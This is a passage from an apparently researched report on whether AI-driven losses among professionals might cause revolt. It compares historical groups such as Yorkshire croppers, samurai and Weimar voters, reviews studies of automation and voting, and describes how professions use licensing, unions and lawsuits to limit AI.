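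But engineers were also overrepresented among Islamist militants who grew up in Western countries, where their job prospects were good. Gambetta and Hertog found engineers on the violent far right but almost never on the violent far left, which drew more students of the humanities and social sciences. They concluded that disappointed ambition and personality, including a strong wish for order, both mattered. If AI ruins careers in both programming and law, programmers and lawyers may want different kinds of politics.

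Most movements with many educated members do not turn to violence. *Students in the streets*, which covers campaigns for regime change between 1900 and 2006, found that campaigns with many students and graduates were more likely to be nonviolent. It also found weaker evidence that these campaigns more often achieved their aims.

### Whose protests change regimes

A group can be overrepresented without deciding the outcome. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were much more likely to lead to democracy, and that result held up under their checks. The result for the urban middle class was mixed. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, they suggest that workers did well because unions, international labour networks and social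 democratic parties helped them coordinate. Peasant movements rarely brought democracy.

Educated people appear more important in a larger dataset. *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,452 movements between 1789 and 2019. According to Dahl (2025), students, workers and intellectuals drive democratic change, while the middle classes usually do not. No single group dominated more than an eighth of the movements. Kurzman and Leahey (2011), in *Intellectuals and Democratization*, also found that countries where more adults had higher education became more democratic between 1989 and 1996. But their measures of the working class and middle class also had significant effects, and national averages cannot show who protested. All these studies are about democratisation, not revolution as such.

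The success of a movement to overthrow a regime seems to depend more on the mix of participants than on the presence of any one group. Dahlum (2023), in *Joining forces*, examined protest campaigns from 1900 to 2013 and found that socially diverse movements toppled authoritarian regimes more often, and that their size did not explain the difference. A broad movement can disrupt more parts of the economy, and its members are more likely to have relatives or friends among soldiers and officials, who may then change sides. Professionals who lost work to AI would therefore probably do better with allies from other groups, but they may struggle to find them if lower earners are gaining. Such allies are not essential, though. Egypt's protesters came mainly from the middle class, and Mubarak still fell within three weeks.

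## Earlier groups that lost well-paid or high-status work

Several earlier groups lost money or status much as professionals may lose them to AI. Their histories test the claim that losses among the better-off cause revolutions, but none closely matches today's upper-middle earners. Some were skilled manual workers, some belonged to the elite, and many of Japan's samurai had high rank but little money. The relevant details for each group are how much they lost and how quickly, whom they could blame, whether anyone compensated them and who took their side.

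### Yorkshire's croppers

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. Among them, the croppers of Yorkshire come closest to today's professionals. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with shears weighing about 40 pounds and earned good wages, according to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*. Two machines threatened their trade. The gig mill raised the nap ready for cutting, and the shearing frame cut it, which took much less skill than cutting by hand.

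The croppers first tried to protect themselves by law. They collected tens of thousands of signatures for petitions to Parliament and raised thousands of pounds in tiny donations to pay for legislation, according to Wakefield Historical Society's *The Luddite Risings of 1812*. They failed, and they also lost the old laws that had protected them. Machine-breaking began in Yorkshire in January 1812.

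By then many other people were in trouble too. Randall (2006) explains in *Engines of Mischief* that Britain's blockade of ports under Napoleon's control provoked the United States into closing its own ports to British ships, which cut off an important market for Yorkshire wool. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 made food expensive. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, argues that machines were the textile workers' easiest target but not their main problem. In his account, the movement faded because the government lifted its trade restrictions, food became cheaper, some employers made concessions, and soldiers and spies suppressed the riots.

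Most croppers probably still had work when the attacks began. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson cited figures showing that Yorkshire had about 100 mechanical shears in 1806 and 1,462 in 1817. By 1817, 35 per cent of 3,378 croppers had no work and another 43 per cent had only some. The violence therefore came early in the trade's decline, when croppers could still hope to limit it. By the 1820s few could find work in the industry, but they did not start another wave of machine-breaking.

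That timing fits the African survey in which expected losses predicted political violence better than past ones. But defeat could explain the later quiet equally well, because the authorities had sent more than 4,000 soldiers to Yorkshire and hanged 17 men at York.

Historians disagree about whether the Luddites had links with revolutionaries. Randall mentions credible reports of delegates travelling between regions, and the authorities feared a plot to overthrow the state. But in July 1812 Earl Fitzwilliam, in his *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, assured the government that the country was not in the alarming state people had supposed. As the Crown's representative in the area, he had good reason to take a plot seriously.

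Hardly anyone with power over the army or the courts took the Luddites' side, which is a more likely reason for their failure than poor organisation. The article in The Conversation that predicted a white-collar rebellion gave poor organisation as one reason, but the croppers' petitions suggest otherwise. So do the weeks of almost nightly attacks around Nottingham in 1811, during which, according to Binfield, the authorities arrested no attackers.

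Handloom weavers in the cotton industry lost even more. Their average pay fell 59 per cent, from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. Much of the early fall probably came from too many people entering the trade because weaving was easy to learn, as later happened when apps opened up taxi driving. The article attributes the fall to power looms, but Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, compared with roughly 240,000 handloom weavers. Hardship in the weaving districts helped to produce a mass movement for political reform rather than revolution. In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform, and cavalry killed up to 18 of them.

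### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers earned less than the croppers and were less organised, but they took part in the largest wave of unrest in English history, beginning in August 1830. It included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Many of the threatening letters sent during the unrest used the name of a fictional leader, Captain Swing.

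In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped to cause the riots. Beating grain from its husks by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Caprettini and Voth searched newspapers and farming surveys for machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of the parishes where they found at least one machine, compared with 13.6 per cent of those where they found none.

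Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption, because parishes with machines might have been more prone to riots anyway, and farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay should have affected riots only by discouraging machines, and before 1830 parishes with more clay were no more or less violent than others.

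By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more incidents, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger figure may overstate the effect because the researchers found only a fraction of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertised one. If the records include about one machine in nine, the effect would be roughly 0.7 incidents per machine. That is still large, as the average parish had 0.3 incidents.

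In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers had more alternatives to farm work, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

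Turchin thinks that machines which replaced less educated workers were politically safer than AI will be, because those workers lacked leaders and organisation. The Swing riots show that such workers can still cause widespread violence, but the riots did not bring down the regime. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth credit the riots with helping to bring about a period of reform, which included the extension of the vote in 1832. The rioters' losses thus changed politics mainly by alarming people at the top.

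### Japan's samurai

The samurai were hereditary warriors who had become officials during two centuries of peace. Lower-ranking samurai led the revolution of 1868, which replaced Japan's military ruler, the shogun, with a government acting in the emperor's name. The new government's leaders then dismantled the privileges of their own class. They created a conscript army in 1873, and in 1876 they banned the wearing of swords and replaced the samurai's stipends with bonds. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, puts the number of households affected at about 400,000, nearly 5 per cent of the population. Their stipends had taken up more than 30 per cent of the state's spending.

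The size of each bond was the old stipend multiplied by a factor that fell as the stipend rose, and bonds for larger stipends also paid a lower interest rate. The table applies the official scale, as given in *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023), to five stipends.

| Old stipend (yen a year) | Bond, as a multiple of the stipend | Interest rate | New income (yen a year) | Share of old income |
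|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 7% | 20 | 98% |
| 90 | 11.5 | 7% | 72 | 81% |
| 220 | 10.25 | 6% | 135 | 62% |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | 5% | 563 | 38% |
| 80,000 | 5 | 5% | 20,000 | 25% |

The conversion sharply compressed incomes, and everyone knew the government had ordered it. Yet the former lords, who lost the largest share of their income, were not the ones who rebelled. They had already accepted the loss of their domains in 1871, partly because the government took over the domains' debts and gave them titles. Poorer samurai kept most of their stipends on paper, but Yamada notes that the interest was too little for most households to live on. They had also lost their monopoly on military service and the right to carry swords.

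Four major revolts broke out within a year. According to EBSCO, those at Hagi and Akizuki in October 1876 each involved several hundred men, and the government quickly suppressed them. The Satsuma Rebellion of 1877 involved more than 30,000 rebels. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped to make the revolution of 1868 and had left the government in 1873. In the account published by Kagoshima Prefecture, the government removed gunpowder from a local store and tried to close the schools Saigō had founded, so his students attacked the store. The immediate cause therefore had little to do with money. The new conscript army defeated the rebels by September.

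Differences between prefectures also count against a purely economic explanation. Bonds were worth 15.6 yen per inhabitant in Kagoshima, the centre of the rebellion, against a national average of 5.7. But the figure was higher in Kōchi (16.6) and Ishikawa (17.6), and neither had a comparable revolt. Samurai from Kōchi led a campaign for an elected parliament, and a group of mostly Ishikawa samurai assassinated the minister Ōkubo Toshimichi in 1878. The comparison is rough because the figures show how much income the government converted in each place, not how much people lost. Still, Kagoshima stood out more for its weapons, its network of schools and a famous general than for its losses.

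Most samurai stayed out of all four revolts. Yamada argues that the government kept the ablest on its side by giving them new work. About 30 per cent of former samurai found jobs in the new state, where they initially held nearly 80 per cent of posts. Others taught or started businesses with government loans. In one survey, only 46 per cent of 342 subsidised projects made money.

Yamada's explanation is plausible, but he doesn't compare samurai who found work with those who didn't. Saigō had given up one of the highest posts in the new state. Many former samurai lost their bonds through speculation, yet no revolt on the scale of 1877 followed. Like the croppers, the samurai rebelled near the start of their decline, not when they were poorest.

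### Southern slaveholders

Slaveholders in the American South had not yet lost anything when their states began to secede from the United States in December 1860. They held almost 4 million people in slavery. The market value of those people had risen steeply during the 1850s, to more than $3 billion. Abraham Lincoln had just won the presidency on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories. He said he would not interfere with it where it already existed, but slaveholders expected his party to destroy it eventually. Mississippi's declaration of the causes of secession warned of "the loss of property worth four billions of money".

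The secession of the American South is the clearest case of people near the top acting on a feared loss. But its leaders were an elite, not salaried professionals, and they already controlled the governments and militias of the states that seceded. They could call conventions, raise taxes and appoint officers without first building a movement. Most white families in the South owned no slaves, yet hundreds of thousands of men from such families fought for the Confederacy. Slavery gave poor white people a legal and social rank above every Black person, which helps explain why their alliance with slaveholders held. By the definition used here, secession was a failed revolt, since the federal government survived and won the war.

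Andrew Hall, Connor Huff and Shiro Kuriwaki found in *Wealth, Slaveownership, and Fighting for the Confederacy* (2019) that slaveowners were more likely to fight than non-slaveowners. To rule out other differences between the two groups, they studied an 1832 lottery in which Georgia gave away land. Winners' households owned more slaves in 1850, and their sons were more likely to join the Confederate army. Wealth gave men more to lose by fighting, but it raised the value of victory even more, because the war was about whether slaveowners would keep that wealth.

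Britain had ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s without a revolt by the owners. Parliament voted them £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, as compensation for freeing roughly 800,000 people. The money probably helped, but the Caribbean planters were also much weaker than those in the American South, because enslaved people greatly outnumbered them and the planters relied on British soldiers for protection. In 1862 Lincoln also offered compensation to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they freed their slaves, but they refused.

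### Germany from 1919 to 1933

Germany between the wars is the most disputed case. Whether the evidence supports the view that a ruined middle class destroyed German democracy depends on which losses and which part of the middle class one considers.

In Germany, inflation caused the first losses. A US dollar cost 4.2 marks before the First World War and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. Families who had lent their savings to the government during the war lost almost all of that money, while people with mortgages had their debts wiped out. A 1925 law restored a quarter of the value of old mortgages to the lenders, but much less of the value of government bonds. Pay gaps in the public sector also narrowed. The real pay of senior officials fell at times to less than half its pre-war level, while unskilled public employees lost a smaller share of theirs.

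These losses do not seem to have turned people directly into Nazis, since the party won few votes in the years that followed. Fewer than 3 per cent of eligible voters supported it in December 1924, and its share of the vote was 2.6 per cent in 1928. A party founded to demand compensation for savers got 1.6 per cent that year. In *The Nazi Voter* (1983), the historian Thomas Childers argued that many middle-class voters first moved to small parties of this kind. The inflation may therefore have weakened old party loyalties without determining which party people would support once the Depression began.

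The professions were also crowded. University enrolment rose from about 60,000 before the war to more than 100,000 in 1931, and the number of lawyers rose from about 12,000 in 1913 to about 19,000 in 1933. In July 1931, a year and a half before Adolf Hitler took office, Nazi students won control of the national student union. Poor job prospects may have strengthened students' hostility to the republic, but they did not create it, since students had moved far to the right before the Depression. In 1927 about three-quarters of those voting in a ballot at Prussian universities chose to keep rules that excluded Jews from the student unions, even though the unions lost their official recognition as a result.

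*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) is the leading statistical study of the wider electorate. King and colleagues compared election results with the 1933 census in 681 districts. Because the ballot was secret, they had to infer how each occupation voted from district totals. If 40 per cent of a district's voters are self-employed and 70 per cent of all its voters choose the Nazis, the other occupations can account for at most 60 of those percentage points. At least 10 points must then come from the self-employed, which means at least a quarter of them voted Nazi. King and colleagues combined limits of this kind with a statistical model that estimated the most likely figure within them.

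| Group | Share of the workforce | Movement to the Nazis by July 1932, when 31% of eligible voters chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 16% | Far above the national figure in most areas |
| Domestic workers and family helpers | 20% | Above it in Protestant areas, below it in many Catholic ones |
| White-collar employees and officials | 14% | Close to it |
| Blue-collar workers | 31% | Close to it |
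| Unemployed | 18% | Below it, with more support for the Communists |

The self-employed included shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and lawyers. The Depression cut their income, but few lost their work. The Nazis promised to protect private property and small businesses, which was less useful to the unemployed. King and colleagues conclude that the people hurt most by the slump split according to their interests. If AI cut the fees of independent professionals and put employed ones out of work, the two groups might likewise support different parties.

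The study provides little direct evidence about professionals, however. Only 19,000 of Germany's roughly 5 million self-employed people were lawyers. White-collar employees and officials are a closer match for salaried earners, and they moved to the Nazis no more than the country as a whole did, although the government had repeatedly cut officials' pay. The method also has limits, since it implies that all but a few per cent of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi, which is hard to take literally. In Catholic areas with high unemployment, the self-employed strongly supported moderate parties, and the researchers could not explain why.

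The sociologist Richard Hamilton came closer to studying the upper-middle band. He used housing to identify rich and poor neighbourhoods and concluded that the better-off were at the core of Nazi support. King and colleagues object that he could do this for only about two dozen areas, which may not have been typical. The evidence therefore supports only part of the usual story about the middle class. Small proprietors who were losing income moved disproportionately to the Nazis, but it is unclear whether people with good salaries did.

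*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, a comparison of several countries, found that the far right gained votes after a long economic decline, but not after a bad year or two. Electoral rules also affected how well such parties did.

The Nazis lost support in November 1932, but conservative politicians persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor in January 1933, expecting to control him. Constitutional rules then broke down, though this was not a revolution as this report defines it. The breakdown required both a large movement of angry voters and help from members of the elite, few of whom were ruined.

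### American wages in the 1940s

Large changes in relative pay can also happen without much political unrest. In *The Great Compression* (1992), Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo compared American men's wages in 1940 and 1950. A man at the 90th percentile earned about four times as much as one at the 10th in 1940, and about three times as much in 1950. During the war, the government had controlled wages and allowed larger increases for the low-paid. Employers also needed more unskilled workers, while the supply of educated workers was growing.

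The gap narrowed mainly because pay rose faster for lower earners. If a low-paid worker's real wage rises by 60 per cent and a well-paid worker's by 15 per cent, the ratio between their wages falls from 4 to about 2.9, though neither has become poorer. Some well-paid people did lose money through higher taxes, but they could regard this as their share of the war effort.

They also had peaceful ways to object. Republicans won Congress in 1946, restricted the power of unions in 1947 and cut income taxes in 1948 over President Truman's veto. Workers' strikes for higher pay were much more disruptive than any protest by professionals. The 1940s are therefore weak evidence that salaried people will accept an actual fall in income, but fairly good evidence that a narrower pay gap is not dangerous in itself.

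### Britain's landed class

Britain's landowners lost both money and power. In the 1870s about 7,000 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). Cheap grain from overseas then cut the price of wheat by more than half by the mid-1890s, and rents fell. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919. In 1911 the House of Lords, which landowners had long dominated, voted by 131 to 114 to give up its permanent veto over laws, after the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote it.

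The decline took more than two generations, so few owners faced sudden ruin. They could sell land and buy shares, and many had income from coal or urban property. In Ireland, where tenants had fought landlords for decades, the government used an act of 1903 to lend tenants the money to buy their farms, and paid landlords a 12 per cent bonus on the price. Landowners also kept their titles and much of their social prestige.

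Britain's landed class came closest to revolt over Ireland's place in the United Kingdom. In 1914 British army officers stationed near Dublin said they would rather leave the army than force Protestants in the north of Ireland to accept a parliament in Dublin. Conservative leaders supported the armed volunteers who were preparing to resist it. Many of those involved belonged to the class that had lost its veto three years earlier. The First World War began before anyone could see how far they would go, but the landed class was more willing to risk violence over the Union than over rents and taxes.

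### Scientists and professionals after the Soviet Union

Russian scientists' incomes fell further and faster than any professionals' incomes have yet fallen because of AI. Consumer prices rose by about 2,500 per cent in 1992, which destroyed savings, and the state stopped paying for much of its research. The number of researchers in Russia fell from about 990,000 in 1990 to about 430,000 in 2000. Many who stayed waited months for their wages. Engineers, doctors and teachers had similar problems.

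These professionals had education and contacts, and many had recent political experience. Scientists, engineers and teachers had been prominent in the demonstrations of 1989 to 1991 that helped end Communist rule, but they protested in the hope of a better system, before the worst of their losses. When the losses came, protest was mostly local, such as the 1998 strike over unpaid wages at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. Russia's violent crisis of October 1993 was a fight between the president and parliament, and ruined professionals did not lead it.

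One reason may be that people could not agree on whom to blame. The political scientist Debra Javeline surveyed about 2,000 Russians in 1998 for *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003) and found that those who blamed a specific culprit for unpaid wages were more likely to protest. Others could not decide whether to blame the president, the government, local officials or their own managers. People rejected by employers because of AI could face the same difficulty.

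After the Soviet collapse, some professionals emigrated, especially to Israel, Germany and the United States, while others took jobs in trade or grew their own food. The financier George Soros soon funded grants of $500 for more than 28,000 scientists, and the economist Ina Ganguli found in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) that recipients were more likely to remain in science. Dollars bought a great deal in Russia at the time, so the sum is a poor guide to what compensation would cost elsewhere.

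### Why some groups revolted

The table sets out the main differences.

| Group | Loss | Clear opponent | Compensation | Armed force or local power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croppers | Feared, then large | Mill owners | Little | Secret groups with few weapons | Machine-breaking |
| Samurai | Sudden | The government | Partial | Yes, in Kagoshima | Armed revolts |
| Slaveholders | Feared | Lincoln's party | None before the war | State governments and militias | Secession and war |
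| German middle class | Repeated | Disputed | Little | A mass party with a paramilitary wing | Nazi votes, then dictatorship |
| Well-paid Americans | Mostly relative | The wartime government | Rising incomes | No | Conservative election victories |
| British landowners | Slow but large | Reforming governments | Partial in Ireland | Allies among army officers | Mostly peaceful decline |
| Post-Soviet professionals | Sudden and very large | Unclear | Little | No | Emigration and other work |

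Neither the size nor the speed of the loss distinguishes the groups that revolted from those that did not. Post-Soviet scientists, for example, lost more than the samurai of Kagoshima but did not revolt. All three groups that revolted had a clear opponent, but so did British landowners, who did not. Compensation may have kept many samurai and Irish landlords quiet, though it was not always needed, or enough, to prevent revolt.

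Control of weapons or a local government before the revolt best distinguishes the groups that mounted large revolts from those that did not. Slaveholders had such control, as did the samurai who mounted the largest revolt, whereas the croppers could only break machines and attack the machines' owners. American lawyers and programmers control neither, so this evidence suggests they would need allies who do. But the pattern is nearly true by definition, because a group with no means of fighting cannot start much of a revolt. British landowners also had friends in the army but did not revolt, so such connections are not always enough.

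When each group acted may be more informative. Slaveholders acted before losing anything, most croppers probably acted while they still had work, and the samurai revolts came within months of the conversion of their stipends into bonds. People seem most dangerous when they still think they can stop or reverse a loss. If so, unrest over AI would be more likely while professionals are fighting to save their careers than after they have lost them.

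Seven cases are too few to establish any of this. Without Germany, three of the remaining six groups revolted and three did not. If a coin toss decided whether each of the six groups met a condition, that condition would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching the pattern exactly. A historian who tried 20 such conditions would have about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. Historians also write more about groups that fought than about groups that quietly changed jobs, so a list of famous cases makes revolt look more common than it is.

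Comparisons within one country are more convincing because they include the places where little happened. Caprettini and Voth's study included thousands of parishes without a riot, and the study of China's exam candidates included many prefectures that produced no revolutionaries. Both found that a loss of work or prospects increased unrest. But neither study covered a rich democracy, where people who lose out can vote against the government.

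## Voting, licensing and lobbying under threat of automation

In a democracy, people who fear for their work can vote against the government, join a union, lobby for a protective law or go to court. All of these are far easier and safer than revolt, so they affect whether losses among the better-off would cause a revolution. The best evidence on voting comes from studies of industrial robots and office computers, which mostly threatened people who earned less than lawyers and consultants.

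### Robots and votes

Robot adoption seems to have increased support for the radical right in western Europe. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters from the late 1990s to 2016. A voter's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because the voter may already have lost a previous job to a robot. The researchers therefore used age, skill level and region to estimate what work each voter would probably have done before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the voter's country adopted robots.

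In a study by three Bocconi University researchers, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. The difference is large because average support for such parties was about 5 per cent. It remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigration, traditional values and a sense of threatened status. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

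Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the US presidency in 2016. They measured how much each industry's use of robots grew between 2011 and 2015, and used local employment in those industries to estimate how exposed 3,108 counties were. Between 2012 and 2016, the Republican share of the vote rose by about 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

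The difference shrinks to about 0.4 points after comparing only counties in the same state and adjusting for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other factors. Local troubles could still distort this figure. Predicting each area's exposure from its 1980 industries, to address this problem, raises the difference to about 0.9 points.

Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point. On the smallest estimate, the average rise in exposure moved about 0.45 points of the vote from Clinton to Trump, which improved his margin by 0.9 points. Anything else that changed one vote in 200 could also have decided the election.

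The workers who moved to the right often still had their jobs. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. He concluded that a sense of relative decline, not poverty, drives support for conservative and right-wing populist parties. In an earlier version of the study, he found that this support faded once people left routine work, whether for a better or worse position. People who lost a routine job responded with economic demands, while those who stayed and feared decline turned to what Kurer calls identity politics.

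Kurer and Bruno Palier explain on LSE Blogs that routine jobs often disappear because employers don't replace people who leave. The "survivors" keep permanent contracts and reasonable pay while their occupation shrinks. AI seems to be affecting some professions in the same way, with less hiring and few layoffs. If professionals react as routine workers did, established lawyers who fear decline may change how they vote even though they have lost nothing yet. That would fit the African survey and the history of the croppers, in which fear of a loss seemed to matter more than the loss.

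However, new technology does not always increase a region's support for populists. In West Germany, areas that adopted more robots and computers lost routine and manufacturing jobs but gained even more jobs in services and non-routine office work, according to *How Technological Change Affects Regional Electorates*. The people who took the new jobs changed the local electorate. AI might not offset job losses in the same way, because it threatens non-routine office work.

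Piero Stanig told PsyPost that he and his co-authors suspected weak unions may help explain why voters moved right and not left. In a later study of 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, because employment moved to industries with fewer union members. This shows that robots weakened unions, but not that weaker unions changed votes.

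Until recently, highly educated people mostly gained from technology, and their politics reflected it. In Britain between 1997 and 2013, the spread of computers was associated with higher turnout among highly skilled workers, and with lower turnout and more support for the anti-EU party UKIP among the less educated. The studies of robots and computers therefore show how people react when technology threatens them, but provide little evidence of how professionals would react.

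### What threatened graduates want

Graduates who feel threatened by automation may shift politically in the same direction as routine workers. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) used a 27-country survey that asked people whether a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was likely to replace them within five years. Graduates who thought so were more likely than other graduates to support populist right-wing parties, and less likely to support left-wing ones. Their views on social policy explained only a small part of the difference. Knotz suspects that a threat makes people more authoritarian, but did not test this.

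The survey ended in November 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. It measured fear of loss rather than actual loss, and people already drawn to populists may simply be gloomier about their prospects. Many of the graduates would have earned too little to count as upper-middle earners.

Researchers disagree about whether such fears increase support for redistribution. Knotz cites earlier work showing that graduates who feel vulnerable want more compensation, such as unemployment benefits, and less spending on training. The pattern held for people with high incomes too. But in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that people worried about technology wanted governments to slow it down, and found little sign that they wanted more compensation. Overall support for slowing the adoption of technology at work was still low.

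Experiments that give some people information about automation and compare them with others who did not receive it have produced conflicting results. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she told people about the threat of automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), or make them less hostile to immigration or trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). In another experiment, described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation.

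People may respond more strongly when the threat is to their own work. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, workers watched videos of an AI model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos changed their support for restrictions such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and cites research in which automation did less than offshoring to win votes for candidates who promised to protect workers. This may be because people find it easier to blame a foreign competitor than a computer.

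Using AI may affect people differently from reading about it. In an experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who had help from generative AI felt no more at risk than others and were less inclined to limit its use, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. That shift is hard to explain by fear for their own jobs. Perhaps they were thinking of other people's jobs.

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether political messages about AI mobilise people. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who saw no message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic message about jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

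About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3 per cent did so on the petition website. Optimistic and balanced messages reduced the share of people willing to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why party leaders had avoided the subject. But their survey is two years old, and American politicians have talked about AI much more since then.

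### Trust in democracy

Fear of AI may lead people to withdraw from politics. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) used survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who believed that AI destroys more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. In experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States, reading that AI replaces labour had similar effects. Granulo told LMU Munich that such beliefs can change if people hear that democratic choices will shape what AI does.

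If job losses make people lose faith in democracy, they may withdraw from politics rather than revolt. In surveys of 23 European countries between 2002 and 2018, people more exposed to automation were less likely to vote or protest. The difference was smaller among people with higher incomes, so professionals may be less likely to withdraw than factory workers were.

What people value in their work may also affect how they react. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers mainly valued pay and benefits, a third the work itself, 23 per cent the company of others and 17 per cent status. Those who mainly valued pay and benefits were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the keenest on redistribution.

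But among the other workers, belief that the political system is "rigged" rose more steeply with the expectation that AI would damage jobs in their industry. The four kinds of worker were about equally common at every income level, so this pattern is not specific to highly paid people. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that fear of AI caused the distrust.

None of these studies followed well-paid professionals before and after AI took their work or cut their pay. Most rely on what people fear or say they would do. They suggest that some threatened graduates distrust the political system and want AI restricted, and that some may move to the populist right. They don't show how many would do so after a real loss, and they provide almost no evidence on whether such people would break the law.

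### How professions protect themselves

Many professionals can limit their losses more directly through regulation than by changing party. In his interview with Rodriguez and colleagues, Webb pointed out that many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also the most heavily regulated. Doctors, lawyers and accountants can "pull up the drawbridge" to stop competition from cutting their pay. Their associations help set professional standards and decide how many people may qualify each year. Webb regards these associations as effectively unions, and expects them to slow AI down for a long time.

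In 2023, for example, he thought AI models were nearly good enough to prescribe medicine, but that it might still be illegal for them to do so ten years later because doctors' organisations would insist on keeping a human in charge. He also accepted that there could be good reasons for caution.

Lawyers also resisted automation in 2023. In January, the American company DoNotPay planned to have its AI tell a defendant through an earpiece how to contest a speeding ticket in court. Its founder dropped the plan, saying state bar officials had warned him that he could go to prison. The Federal Trade Commission later found that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" was as good as a human one, and ordered it to pay $193,000. The licensing rules thus protected clients from a product that might not have worked, as well as shielding lawyers from a competitor.

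Therapists won much broader protection in August 2025, when Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law, which allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Workers without a licence can use union contracts to limit their employers' use of AI. In November 2025 journalists at Politico won an arbitration case against the company's use of AI. According to *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026), the company had to shut down two tools in May 2026 that had published error-filled reports without an editor's review. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, wants a veto over any technology that affects patient care. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, wants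 guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts.

Liability rules help people whose job is to check work. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who signs a document remains responsible for it, so firms still need someone with a licence to read what AI writes, though they may not need a junior to write the first draft.

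Courts can also make AI companies pay for the work they use. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a case about pirated books. The money goes to writers and publishers of already published books, so aspiring writers who cannot find a publisher get none of it.

Some of the professionals most exposed to AI have little such protection. Programmers and management consultants generally need no licence, and few belong to a union. Governments can also let AI into licensed work. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system can renew some common prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, once doctors have checked an initial batch. Renewing a prescription is a narrower power than prescribing a new drug, but Utah allowed it much sooner than Webb's example would suggest.

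Technology companies also lobby, and many supported a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which could have blocked laws like the one in Illinois. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The companies have much more money than therapists or social workers, but professions can campaign in all fifty states, and a company that wants to operate nationally has to deal with every state.

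### Who pays for protection

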